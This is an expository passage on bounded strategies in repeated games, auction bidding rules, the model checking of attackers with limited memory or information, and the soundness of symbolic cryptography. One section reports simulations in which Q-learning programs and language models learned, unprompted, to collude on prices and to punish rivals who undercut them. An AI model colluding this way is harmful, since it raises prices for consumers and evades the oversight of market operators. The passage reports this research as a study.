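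Now suppose each player is a machine with between 2 and 99 states, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, which takes two states. A player could gain only by cooperating until round 100 and then defecting. But while its partner keeps cooperating, a machine with at most 99 states moves through them in a fixed order and must repeat one by round 100, so it defects by round 99 or not at all. Defecting in round 99 gains one point but loses two in round 100. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but it stops being one if a player has a hundredth state, because that player can count to the last round and defect then.

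Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that cooperation can survive among machines that are large enough to count the rounds. As Neyman restates the result in his survey, for every positive integer c, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/c) and T^c states, there is an equilibrium with random choices in which the payoff is within 1/c of full cooperation. The usual way to achieve this is to make the agreed play so demanding that it leaves the machines no states for counting.

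A more general theorem in the survey requires only that the smaller machine's size be subexponential in T, with no limit on the size of the other. If both sizes are exponential in T with a large enough constant, the limits have no effect and both players again defect in every round. Replacing one limited player with an unlimited one can therefore break a particular equilibrium without ruling out cooperation in another.

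The conclusion also depends on whether players are limited to simple strategies or merely prefer them. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied players who choose, among the machines that achieve the highest average payoff, the one with the fewest states. Each player's machine must be optimal in this sense at every stage of the game. Cooperation then cannot be the outcome, because a state that exists only to punish defection is never used while both players cooperate. A player would remove that state to get a smaller machine, and the other could then defect without being punished.

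### Bidding rules in keyword auctions

The mechanism that supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can also support a cartel. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions*, by Belardinelli and colleagues, applies natural strategies to a market where this matters. Whenever someone searches for a keyword, the search engine auctions the advertising slots on the results page. The highest bidder gets the best slot, the second-highest gets the next best, and so on, and each pays the bid just below its own for every click. Each advertiser sees the slots and prices but knows only its own valuation of a click.

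Under balanced bidding, the first rule in the paper, an advertiser assumes that the other bids will stay the same. It picks the most profitable slot at current prices, then bids the amount at which the next better slot would be equally profitable. Suppose a click is worth €1, slot 1 gets clicks from 10% of searches at 80 cents each, and slot 2 gets them from 5% at 40 cents. Slot 1 would earn the advertiser 2 cents per search and slot 2 would earn it 3, so it targets slot 2. It bids 70 cents, because slot 1 at that price would also earn 3 cents per search.

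| Rule | Change from balanced bidding | What the paper proves if everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | – | Settles with two slots; no such guarantee with three or more |
| Restricted | Targets no slot better than the current one | Always settles |
| Knowledge-based | As restricted, but never bids above the known valuation of the target slot's holder | Prices no higher than under the restricted rule |
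| Balanced with recall | Switches to the restricted rule once an outcome repeats | Always settles |

"Settles" means that the auction reaches and stays at the outcome of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a design in which bidding one's true valuation is always optimal. In that outcome, no advertiser would rather have the slot above its own at the current price. The paper proves that this property makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium for every bound k.

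The apparent robustness to changes in k arises because the formula for equilibrium compares payoffs in the next round only. In that round, a strategy matters only through a single bid, and an advertiser can make any bid with the one-symbol strategy "always bid this amount", so more complex strategies add nothing. They could matter over several rounds, for example if an advertiser bids high to make a rival pay more and so pushes it to bid less later. The paper mentions such vindictive bidding but does not analyse its long-term effects.

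The rules are also less simple than they sound. A condition cannot compute a bid, so the list needs a separate rule for every combination of bid and slot. With 101 possible bids and three slots, balanced bidding takes 304 rules. The version with recall has to name each outcome that might repeat, which takes more than a billion rules with four advertisers, even after excluding impossible outcomes. That list would exceed any reasonable limit on length, although a person can describe the strategy in one sentence.

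Repeated auctions can have many other equilibria, including some in which advertisers keep bids low and punish anyone who raises them. The paper quotes Edelman and colleagues on why these may not arise in practice. They argue that the strategies are usually complex and require precise knowledge of the market, and that advertisers would need software authorised by the search engine. They add that "search engines are unlikely to permit strategies that would allow advertisers to collude". This argument is about what is realistic, and it assumes that collusion is complicated and that the search engine would recognise it.

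### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Experiments with learning programs cast doubt on both assumptions. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two programs set prices against each other. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each action will earn in each situation. In the basic version, each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round, so its strategy was a table with 15 × 15 = 225 entries.

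The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating or being told to collude. They typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. This kind of punishment requires remembering only one round, so a limit on memory would not rule it out. A gatekeeper who read the code before training would find only a general learning method.

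The main objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that hardly changed, and a real firm would lose money while its program experimented. The slow learning is less of a problem for language models, which come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models soon reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The paper reports similar effects in auctions. These are simulations with few competitors, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in real markets.

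A low bound k therefore does not protect an auction designer against collusion. The equilibrium formula for keyword auctions would also miss it. A bidder who keeps its bid low to avoid later punishment gives up profit in the next round, so the formula would classify this behaviour as unstable, even though the threat of punishment may sustain it for as long as the auction runs. A check can detect such collusion only if it compares payoffs over many rounds and includes strategies that react to rivals' past actions.

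## When checking limited opponents covers unlimited ones

In some games, an opponent with little or no memory can achieve everything an unlimited one can, so checking only the limited opponents covers all opponents. Whether this is true depends mainly on the goals and on what the players can see.

### Attackers who see the whole state

An attacker who sees the whole state gains nothing from memory if its goal is to reach certain states or to stay within a certain set. The algorithm for plain ATL shows why. For a reachability goal, it starts with the goal states in round 0 and adds other states in later rounds. From a state added in round 5, the attacker has an action that leads to a state added in round 4 or earlier, whatever the others do. If it always takes such an action, it gets closer to the goal at each step, and its choice depends only on the current state.

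Memory does not help the attacker in states that the algorithm never adds. In each of these states, the other agents can respond to any action of the attacker in a way that leads to another such state, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the current one. A strategy with recall still picks one action after each history, so the other agents can always respond this way, and the play never reaches the goal. For a safety goal, the algorithm removes states instead. In each remaining state, the attacker has an action that keeps the play among the remaining states, and it can choose that action without memory.

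The same reasoning applies to a team whose members all see the whole state. So a proof that no memoryless attacker can force a breach also holds for attackers with unlimited memory. Vester notes that this equivalence between memoryless and unlimited-memory attackers fails for the richer goals of ATL*.

The proof also doesn't cover attackers who, like the earlier fraudster, succeed by chance. Suppose an intruder and a guard each pick one of two channels in every round, and the intruder gets in when the picks match. Under ATL, the intruder counts as unable to get in. But if the intruder picks by tossing a coin each round, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being outside after ten rounds, whatever the guard does.

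### Attackers who face a fixed program

If the defender's program has memory, a memoryless attacker may miss a weakness in it. Suppose a program with four memory states protects a system with ten states. The system's state and the program's memory state together determine the program's action and its next memory state. In each of the 10 × 4 = 40 combinations, only the attacker has a choice, and each available action leads to one next combination. The game is therefore a graph with 40 nodes, called the product graph. An attack is a path in this graph from the starting node to a node where the system is in a bad state.

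If such a path exists, so does one that visits no node twice, because the attacker can skip any loop. This path has at most 39 moves and uses only one action at each node. To follow it, the attacker must know which node it has reached. It can see the system's state and work out the program's memory state by running a copy of the program, which takes four memory states. So if any attacker can break the system, an attacker with four memory states can too. In general, an attacker who can follow the play needs no more memory states than the program has.

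However, it may need just as many. Suppose the program catches any break-in attempt during the first three rounds and then stops watching, and the system looks the same until someone tries. An attacker must wait three rounds and then act. An attacker with three memory states that sees nothing new will either act by the third round or never act. A check against all attackers with up to three memory states would therefore approve a program that an attacker with four can defeat.

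The same bound applies if the program must reach some state and the attacker wants to prevent it. The attacker then needs a path that leads into a loop without passing through that state, and one action per node is again enough.

For more complex goals, the attacker may also have to remember its own progress. An intruder who must visit both ends of the earlier corridor needs two memory states, even against a guard who does nothing and whose program has only one. If a deterministic automaton with j states can track the goal, an attacker needs at most j times as many memory states as the program has.

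To check a given program, an analyst can search the graph instead of listing limited attackers. The search visits each node once and covers every attacker. Even if the attacker had only two actions at each of the 40 nodes, there would be 2⁴⁰ limited attackers, or about a trillion, to list.

The attacker's copy stays in step with the program only if the program makes no random choices. If the program does make random choices, the analyst can add each possible choice to the graph as another branch. If no path then leads to a bad state, the program is safe against every attacker. If a path does, an attacker may be able to follow it only when the random choices happen to fall the right way.

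### Long-run averages

Some requirements concern an average over an endless run, such as a warehouse's throughput. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) studies claims that a coalition has a single strategy that both achieves a temporal goal and keeps such averages at or above given thresholds.

In his example, two robots carry pallets from a left and a right loading bay, and each bay serves its own production line. Both robots have to choose the same bay. Other traffic can block the aisle before a delivery, which forces the robots into a recovery step, but it cannot block the next attempt. A delivery is worth 4 points to its line, and a recovery costs both lines 1 point. If the robots alternate between the bays, which takes two memory states, a cycle with one delivery from each bay has only a few possible results:

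| Blockages in the cycle | Steps | Points for each line | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |

Every endless run consists of such cycles, so no traffic can push the average below 1/3, however much it remembers.

Najib proves that if a coalition's finite-memory strategy beats every finite-memory opponent, it beats every opponent. This is because if any opponent can violate the temporal goal or push an average below its threshold against such a strategy, a finite-memory opponent can too.

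The proof again uses the finite graph produced by fixing the coalition's strategy. A long path in this graph consists of loops and a short remainder, whose effect on the average disappears over time. So if the average of an endless path falls below the threshold, the average of some reachable loop does too, and the opponent can go to this loop and repeat it forever. An opponent who can violate the temporal goal can also do so with a path that ends in a loop. The proof assumes perfect information and players who do not randomise.

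The theorem limits the opponents' memory, but the coalition may gain from unlimited memory. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it works and nothing for each step it reports, and it must report infinitely often. If it reports in steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its average approaches 1. An agent with finite memory cannot keep lengthening the gaps between reports, so its average stays below 1. Najib proves that finite memory can reach every threshold below the best that unlimited memory can achieve, but that the memory required can grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator. In this example, an average of 0.99 takes about a hundred memory states and 0.999999 takes about a million.

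This matters if the agent is an attacker, because only an attacker with unlimited memory can secure an average of 1 here. To cover all attackers, an analyst can test finite-memory ones against a slightly lower threshold. If none of them could secure even 0.99, Najib's result would rule out an average of 1 for every attacker.

### Long rule lists for simple machines

A bound on memory states does not translate into a useful bound k for NatATL. If each state of the model has its own proposition, a memoryless attacker needs at most one single-symbol rule per state, so a NatATL check of a single attacker with k equal to the number of states covers every memoryless attacker. With perfect information and a reachability or safety goal, the check therefore also covers every attacker with recall. The ticket machine has eleven states, so k = 11 is enough.

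In a system with twenty yes-or-no variables, each rule has to describe its state by combining the variables, which takes 49 symbols on average. A list with one rule for each of the roughly one million states therefore has about 51 million symbols. Many attacks will have shorter descriptions, but the theorem does not guarantee one. Checking the property in plain ATL is the better choice because it settles the same question in one pass through the model's transitions.

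The guaranteed length grows even faster when the attacker has memory. For the attacker with four memory states and ten system states, Gruber and Holzer's general conversion gives expressions of up to 4⁴ × 10 = 2,560 letters. The list may need one rule for each of the 40 nodes, for a total of over 100,000 letters. This is a worst case, since the attacker who waits three rounds needs only eight symbols, but it means the product-graph argument cannot justify a check at k = 50.

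### Bounding an attacker's ability from both sides

An attacker who sees only part of the state is harder to check exactly, but an analyst can look for lower and upper bounds on what it can do. Searching only some of its strategies, such as the simple ones, gives a lower bound, because if one of them works, the attack exists. Giving the attacker more information or freedom than it really has gives an upper bound, because if it fails even then, the real attacker fails too. Only the upper bound can therefore support a claim that the attacker cannot succeed.

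*Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues, 2019) constructs both bounds for ATL. It translates a formula φ into a lower bound L(φ), which implies φ, and an upper bound U(φ), which φ implies. The upper bound lets the coalition see the whole state, which amounts to allowing it "lucky guesses whenever uncertain". Negation swaps the two translations, because an upper bound on what an attacker can do gives a lower bound on the claim that it can't.

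The bounds are computed for memoryless strategies, but the upper bound also covers attackers with recall. This is because an attacker with a partial view can do no more than one who sees everything, and an attacker who sees everything gains nothing from memory. The same holds for teams, so a polynomial-time check can sometimes prove that a team of attackers cannot achieve its goal, even though the exact problem is undecidable for teams with recall.

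The upper bound can also be far too loose. For example, it does not rule out the robbery in the earlier bank example, because a robber who sees the code can always open the safe.

Computing a good lower bound is harder. One method builds up the winning states step by step, as in plain ATL, but requires the agent's action at each step to work from every state it considers possible. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2016) prove in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* that this method gives neither a lower nor an upper bound. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) reports that the method was much faster than exact checking, but that its verdicts did not correlate with the correct ones.

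The step-by-step method can miss a strategy that works. Suppose that fog prevents a robot from telling two neighbouring squares apart. Walking forward takes it from the first square to the second, and from the second into the open, so this strategy works from both squares. But the method accepts the two squares only if a single action leads directly from both to states it has already accepted. Walking forward from the first square only reaches the second, which has not yet been accepted, so the method accepts neither.

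Their remedy is to treat crossing a whole group of indistinguishable states as one step, during which the agent sticks to a single action. In the fog, walking forward then counts as one step into the open from either square. For single agents, checking takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. For larger coalitions, it can still require an exponential-time search.

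### How close the bounds come in experiments

The 2019 study tested both bounds on a simple election and on the last tricks of bridge games. It compared them with MCMAS, a model checker that gives exact answers, and stopped any run that reached 48 hours. One formula for the election means that a coercer can ensure that a voter either votes as instructed or gets punished, which is true. Another means that the voter can avoid both, which is false. The times for the bounds are in seconds and exclude the time taken to build the model, which was 158 seconds for five voters.

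| Claim | Voters | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercer can enforce | 2 | 225 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 14.8 |
| Coercer can enforce | 5 | 662,529 | 5,626 | 9.1 | timeout |
| Voter can escape | 5 | 662,529 | 102 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

The two bounds agreed in every case, so they always gave a definite answer. They saved a great deal of time when checking the coercer's ability, where the exact check already failed to finish with three voters. For the voter's inability, however, the exact check was faster. With six voters it still finished in 0.17 seconds, while the program for the bounds ran out of memory. Security claims usually need verdicts of inability, and for these the bounds showed no advantage on this benchmark.

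The bridge experiments tested whether the declarer, who plays her own cards and her partner's, could be certain of winning most of the remaining tricks. The upper bound assumes that all cards are face up. With four cards in each hand, the models had about 618,000 states on average. In 18 of 20 random deals, computing the lower bound produced a winning strategy. In the other two, the declarer could not be certain of winning even with all cards face up. The upper bound took less than a second to compute and the lower bound about six minutes, while the exact check timed out.

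The gap between the bounds widened when the declarer was absent-minded and did not see the cards on the table until the end of each trick. With three cards in each hand, the lower bound settled 13 of 20 deals and the upper bound settled three, leaving four undecided. The gap widened as expected, because the upper bound ignores everything the declarer misses. Jamroga and colleagues also suggest that the bounds may have agreed so well in the election partly because its players had nearly perfect information.

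Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim (2025), in *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models*, compute a lower bound from a model of one agent instead of the whole system. They tested whether a voter can vote for a certain candidate without handing over a receipt. When voters could vote more than once, building the full model took over two hours with only four voters. Building the voter's model took about 19 seconds with up to nine voters and less than a minute with 50, and the check took less than a hundredth of a second. The method covers only single agents and goals that the agent can observe. Because it gives only a lower bound, it cannot prove that a coercer is powerless.

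### Increasing the attacker's memory step by step

Another approximation is to limit agents' recall and raise the limit until the answer is clear. *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, 2018) considers agents who remember only the last n states. As with the bound k, success at one limit guarantees success at higher limits, but failure at one limit does not rule out success at a higher one.

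They show this with a coin game that resembles the earlier example of the blue and red states. The first player chooses heads or tails while the second player watches. The coin is then hidden for some rounds before the second player has to name the side. If it is hidden for ten rounds, a player who remembers the last ten states cannot be sure of winning, but one who remembers eleven can.

To get reliable negative answers, Belardinelli and colleagues add a third truth value, "undefined". A claim that a coalition can achieve a goal is true if the coalition has a limited-recall strategy for achieving it, false if the other side has a limited-recall strategy for preventing it, and undefined otherwise. Because a verdict of "false" requires a strategy that prevents the goal, it remains correct if the coalition gets more memory. In the coin game, the verdict is undefined for a player who remembers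 too little and becomes true once the memory limit is high enough.

The algorithm raises n until the verdict is true or false, or until n reaches a chosen maximum. Even in very simple games, it can fail to reach a true or false verdict. In the game with two channels, neither side has a strategy that guarantees its goal, so the verdict stays undefined for every n. Plain ATL immediately shows that the intruder cannot guarantee entry, so an analyst should compute the upper bound from perfect information first.

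Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2022) added the method to MCMAS in a longer article, also called *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities*. They give an upper bound of exponential time for the algorithm with a maximum n, whereas the earlier paper gave a bound of polynomial memory. In *An Abstraction-based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone keep full recall and instead approximate the players' information by replacing the game with a simpler one in which everyone sees the whole state.

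### Attackers with a partial view

The product-graph bound assumed that the attacker sees the system's state. If the attacker of the ten-state system knows where the play starts but sees nothing after that, it can still plan a path of up to 39 moves in advance, because only its own moves are undetermined. But it has to count its moves, which may take 39 memory states instead of four. If it doesn't know the starting node either and needs a plan that works from every possible one, it has to track the set of nodes where the play could be. With 40 nodes, there are over a trillion such sets.

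*Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones* (Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) examines how the difficulty of verification depends on what a single agent sees and remembers.

| Agent | Any partial view | Confuses only a few states at a time | Has only a few different observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | polynomial time |
| With recall | exponential time | polynomial time | exponential time |

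"A few" means that there is a fixed limit on how many states can look alike, or on the number of different observations. For an agent with recall, the check takes exponential time even with only two different observations.

The middle column shows that simple attackers are not always easier to check. An agent with recall can keep track of the set of states it might be in, and these sets can serve as the states of a new game with perfect information. If the agent never confuses more than three states, the new game is at most about eight times as large as the old one. For groups of twenty, the factor could be about a million. A memoryless agent cannot keep track of such sets, so the algorithm has to search for one action per observation that works in every situation. An analyst who assumes that a lone attacker with a nearly complete view has no memory may therefore face a harder check and get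 a weaker claim about what the attacker cannot do.

In the last column, the restriction does save work. A memoryless strategy assigns one action to each observation, so there are finitely many strategies and an algorithm can try them all. But an agent that observes little has the most to gain from memory, so its failure without memory is weak evidence that it would also fail with memory.

For teams whose members have different views, no algorithm can calculate from the model how much memory is enough. If one could, checking all strategies up to that size would solve the undecidable problem.

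Chance can make the memory requirements extreme even where finite memory is enough. Chatterjee and Doyen (2014), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, study games in which actions have random effects and a player wants to reach a target with probability 1. They prove that a player who sees everything and does not randomise may need a non-elementary number of memory states against an opponent with a partial view. Such a number outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2 to the power 2 to the power n. A tower of five twos already has 19,729 digits. A finite memory bound therefore covers every opponent in these games, but no computer could check all the strategies within it.

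## Limiting an opponent's computing time

Cryptographers limit how long an attacker may compute, rather than its memory or the length of its rules. They have also developed the most complete argument for extending a guarantee from simple attackers to capable ones. Dima and Jamroga brought this kind of limit on computing time into the verification of multi-agent systems.

### Programs for a growing family of games

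Dima and Jamroga object to fixed bounds. They ask why, if a coffee machine counts as usable because a recipe of 10 symbols gets an espresso, 11 symbols should be too complex, and why the limit isn't 15. They propose looking at how the effort grows instead. For a coffee machine that comes in ever more sophisticated versions, a designer could require that the effort of getting an espresso grow at most linearly with the machine's sophistication.

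Their models therefore form an infinite family, usually indexed by a security parameter such as key length. A general strategy is a Turing machine that reads a description of one game from the family and everything the agent has observed so far, then outputs an action. It must halt on every input. Its running time is the number of steps it takes to make one decision, relative to the length of its input. A coalition has uniform ability within a complexity class, such as polynomial time, if each member has a single machine for the whole family and the machines together win every game while running within that class. Like the bound k, the time limit applies only to the coalition, so a defender's ability still holds against faster opponents.

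In the running example, a coffee machine serves n people. Alice makes the first half of n button presses and Bob makes the rest, and each press either requests sugar or doesn't. The machine counts m requests in total and computes the m-th Fibonacci number (each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it). Bob gets sugar if the result is odd. He can ensure this by computing the Fibonacci number for the current count before the last press and requesting sugar only if that number is even, because the next one is then odd.

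A naive program for this takes exponential time in n, but one that stores intermediate results takes linear time. Bob can do even better, because a Fibonacci number is even exactly when its position is a multiple of three. He only has to make sure the final count isn't one. As with a long rule list, a slow program is weak evidence that a task is hard, because someone may find a faster one.

### A game that needs more than polynomial time

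To show that the choice of complexity class matters, Dima and Jamroga build another game from Boolean satisfiability. A refuter secretly picks a clause of a formula. A verifier then declares each variable true or false in a fixed order. The verifier wins as soon as a declaration makes the chosen clause true, and loses if none does.

Their example is (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃). A verifier that declares every variable true wins at x₁ if the refuter picked the first clause, and at x₃ if it picked the second. A verifier that declares x₁ true and x₃ false loses to the second clause. The verifier never learns which clause the refuter picked, so it must make the same declarations against every clause. It is therefore sure to win exactly when its declarations make the whole formula true.

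In the family of games for all satisfiable formulas, an exponential-time program can win every game by trying assignments until one works. If a polynomial-time program could also win them all, anyone could use it to test an arbitrary formula by building the game and playing the program against each clause in turn. If the program wins every time, its declarations satisfy the formula. If it loses even once, the formula is unsatisfiable, because the program wins every game built from a satisfiable formula. This test would solve satisfiability in polynomial time and prove P = NP, which most researchers believe to be false. So if P differs from NP, the verifier has exponential-time ability in this family but no polynomial-time ability.

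The test also runs the program on unsatisfiable formulas, which lie outside the family, and the proof relies on the rule that strategies halt on every input. Dima and Jamroga conjecture that the result doesn't need this rule. A timer can replace it. If the program runs longer than it would need for a satisfiable formula of that length, the tester stops it and counts a loss.

The result describes how computing time grows with problem size and guarantees no protection at any particular size. With twenty variables, the exponential-time program has about a million assignments to try, which takes an ordinary computer about a second.

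### One attack for all sizes, or a new one for each

Uniform ability requires a single program for the whole family. Dima and Jamroga also define adaptive ability, which allows a different program for each game as long as one time limit covers them all. In the satisfiability family, the verifier has this ability in polynomial time. The program for each satisfiable formula can have a satisfying assignment written into it, so it only has to count its turns and output the next value.

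Uniform ability always implies adaptive ability, but adaptive ability does not always imply uniform ability if P differs from NP. Proving that an intruder lacks uniform ability is therefore a weaker guarantee than proving that it lacks adaptive ability. Dima and Jamroga argue that a defender should worry as much about adaptive attacks as about uniform ones. When a designer lengthens the keys to stop one attack, the intruder may spend some time preparing another that works efficiently against the new length.

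However, their definition doesn't limit that preparation time or require that anyone be able to find the program. This can make adaptive attackers unrealistically strong. If each game in the family contains one fixed secret key, a fast program with that key written into it always exists, so every cipher counts as broken. To get a meaningful answer, an analyst has to make the choice of key a hidden move within the game, so that one program must work against every key.

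Even then, a verdict that the attacker can't win is weaker than cryptographic security because, as with the earlier fraudster, an attack that usually succeeds doesn't count as winning. Dima and Jamroga leave probabilistic strategies to future work.

### Why no general algorithm can check it

The model-checking problem takes a program that generates the games, a goal, a coalition and a complexity class. Dima and Jamroga prove that the problem is undecidable even for a single agent with a single action. For any Turing machine, let the n-th game replay the first n steps of the machine's run while the agent can only wait. Waiting avoids the halting state in every game exactly when the machine never halts. The agent has no choices to make, so the undecidability comes entirely from having infinitely many games.

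A single game can also be undecidable if the coalition has two members. In Dima and Ţiplea's earlier proof, two agents with different views can stay safe forever only by simulating a Turing machine. To choose its action after n simulated steps, an agent can run the machine from the start for n steps, which takes polynomial time in n. So whenever the pair has a winning strategy, it also has one that runs in polynomial time, and the problem remains undecidable under the time limit.

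With one agent and one game, the problem is decidable, again because the limit on computing time makes no difference. If the agent can win at all, it can win with a finite-state machine that reads its observations once, in linear time. The limit can therefore matter for a single agent only if the games grow. Dima and Jamroga know of no interesting class of problems for which an algorithm can decide whether a fast solution exists, so people have had to prove such claims case by case, though cryptographers have found a way to reuse one proof for many cases.

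### From a short list of operations to every fast attacker

Protocol designers often reason about encryption symbolically, an approach that goes back to Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. They treat a message as an expression such as enc(K, M), "M encrypted under key K", and give the attacker a fixed list of operations. The Dolev–Yao attacker can pair two messages, split a pair, and encrypt or decrypt with a key it has. It cannot guess a key, measure a ciphertext's length or alter some of its bits, because those operations are not on the list. A program can therefore check what this attacker can learn.

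A real attacker works on strings of bits and can run any program. Abadi and Rogaway (2002), in *Reconciling two views of cryptography*, proved that the short list is still enough under certain conditions. Their theorem compares two expressions by what the attacker sees in each. An attacker that receives the key K₃ together with enc(K₃, enc(K₂, K₁)) can remove the outer layer of encryption but not the inner one. Its view, called a pattern, is K₃ together with enc(K₃, □), where □ stands for a ciphertext it can't open. The pair of K₃ and enc(K₃, enc(K₁, 0)) has the same pattern, so the Dolev–Yao attacker cannot tell the two pairs apart.

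To connect this with real attackers, Abadi and Rogaway turn each expression into random bit strings by generating actual keys and running an actual encryption algorithm. The key length grows with a security parameter η. An attacker is any probabilistic program that runs in polynomial time in η. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed c, it eventually falls below 1/η^c. The theorem is as follows:

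Every polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible advantage in telling apart the bit strings of two expressions if the expressions have the same pattern (apart from the names of keys), neither contains a key cycle, and the encryption scheme is type-0 secure.

A key cycle occurs when a key encrypts itself, directly or through other keys, as when K₁ encrypts K₂ and K₂ encrypts K₁. A scheme that meets the ordinary definitions of security can still be insecure when there is a key cycle. For example, it could encrypt every message normally except the key itself, which it would send unencrypted. It would still meet the definitions, because an attacker without the key cannot submit it as a message. Symbolic methods typically allow key cycles without warning of the problem.

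Type-0 security means that a ciphertext hides the message's content and length, and that two ciphertexts don't reveal whether they contain the same message or use the same key. To test for this, an attacker submits messages to two encryption boxes. Either each box encrypts what it receives under its own key, or both boxes ignore the input and encrypt one fixed message under a shared key. A scheme is type-0 secure if no polynomial-time attacker can tell these two situations apart with more than a negligible advantage. Abadi and Rogaway show that two standard ways of using a block cipher meet every requirement except hiding the length, assuming that the cipher is good. Padding every message to the same length hides the length too, but is less efficient.

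The proof replaces unreadable ciphertexts with encryptions of a fixed message, one key at a time. For example, the attacker can decrypt nothing in the pair enc(K₂, K₁), enc(K₁, 0), or in the same pair with 1 instead of 0.

1. In the first pair, K₂ occurs only as an encryption key. Replace enc(K₂, K₁) with an encryption of the fixed message. An attacker that noticed the change could break the encryption scheme.
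2. Now K₁ also occurs only as an encryption key, so the same argument allows the replacement of enc(K₁, 0).
3. Do the same to the second pair. Both pairs have now become identical in form.

These replacements turn one pair into the other in four small steps. If an attacker could tell the original pairs apart with an advantage of 4 percentage points, it would have an advantage of at least 1 point at one of the steps, and that would be an attack on the scheme itself.

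The order of the replacements is essential. Starting with K₁ would fail because the pair still contains K₁ in encrypted form, and anyone trying to use the attacker to break the scheme would have to produce that ciphertext without knowing K₁. In a key cycle, no key can be replaced first, so the argument cannot start.

The theorem covers an eavesdropper who studies data encrypted with shared keys. Abadi and Rogaway left for later work signatures and complete protocols, in which the attacker can also intercept and change messages. Adão's thesis, *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Security Protocols*, removes two of the theorem's restrictions. It allows key cycles by requiring more of the encryption scheme, and it allows ciphertexts that reveal message length by using a more general class of logics.

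### Listing what the attacker cannot do

If the modeller's list of permitted operations omits something that real attackers can do, an insecure protocol may pass the check. In *Towards Unconditional Soundness*, Bana and Comon-Lundh (2012) instead let the symbolic attacker do anything that does not contradict an assumption about the cryptography.

The analyst writes these assumptions as axioms. One might be that an attacker cannot tell apart two encrypted messages of equal length if the key has been used only for encryption. The analyst then assumes that an attack succeeds and looks for a contradiction with the axioms. If there is one, and the axioms are true of the real scheme, no polynomial-time attacker can carry out that attack. If there is no contradiction, either the attack is real or an axiom is missing.

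Omitting an axiom therefore leads to a false alarm, whereas omitting an operation of the Dolev–Yao attacker could hide an attack. The method resembles the upper bounds of the previous section, which gave the attacker more information than it has. A false axiom could still hide an attack, because it rules out something the attacker can do.

Bana and Comon-Lundh no longer need to rule out in advance key cycles or attackers who take over participants during a run. An analyst with only the ordinary axioms cannot prove anything that depends on a key encrypted under itself. *Computationally Complete Symbolic Attacker and Key Exchange* adds axioms for protocols that send keys, including axioms for encryption schemes that remain secure when messages depend on the key.

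The 2012 version of the method covers bad events, such as an attacker learning a secret. Many privacy requirements are instead that two situations look the same to an observer, who cannot tell, for instance, who voted for whom. In *A Computationally Complete Symbolic Attacker for Equivalence Properties*, Bana and Comon-Lundh extended the method to these requirements and provided a small library of reusable axioms. In *Verification Methods for the Computationally Complete Symbolic Attacker Based on Indistinguishability*, Bana, Chadha and colleagues regard this extension as the real breakthrough and develop proof methods for it.

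Software can do part of the work of finding the contradiction. *A tool for automating the computationally complete symbolic attacker* (Comon-Lundh, Cortier and Scerri, 2014) presented an early program for the 2012 version. Squirrel, a more recent proof assistant, uses the version for indistinguishability. A person directs the proof, and Squirrel checks each step.

### What the bounds rest on

All these proofs show only that breaking the protocol would require breaking the encryption or the signature scheme, and nobody has proved that either is hard to break. Designers estimate the difficulty from the best known attack. In July 2026, such an estimate failed for HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers.

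HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising that two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, have the same shape. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow a faster attack, but left open whether anyone could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert on lattices, and needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing costs to find, develop and verify the attack.

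For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). At the same rate, 2⁶⁴ steps would take about 28,000 years on that server.

The attack did not invalidate any theorem. If a voting protocol had used HAWK, a proof that forging a ballot requires forging a HAWK signature would still be correct, but the forgery would take less computation than HAWK's designers had promised. The attack still takes exponential time, so it does not refute even the statement that no polynomial-time attacker can break HAWK. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the designers withdrew it. One of them, Leo Ducas,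 says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the failure came from HAWK's specific design, not the underlying mathematics.

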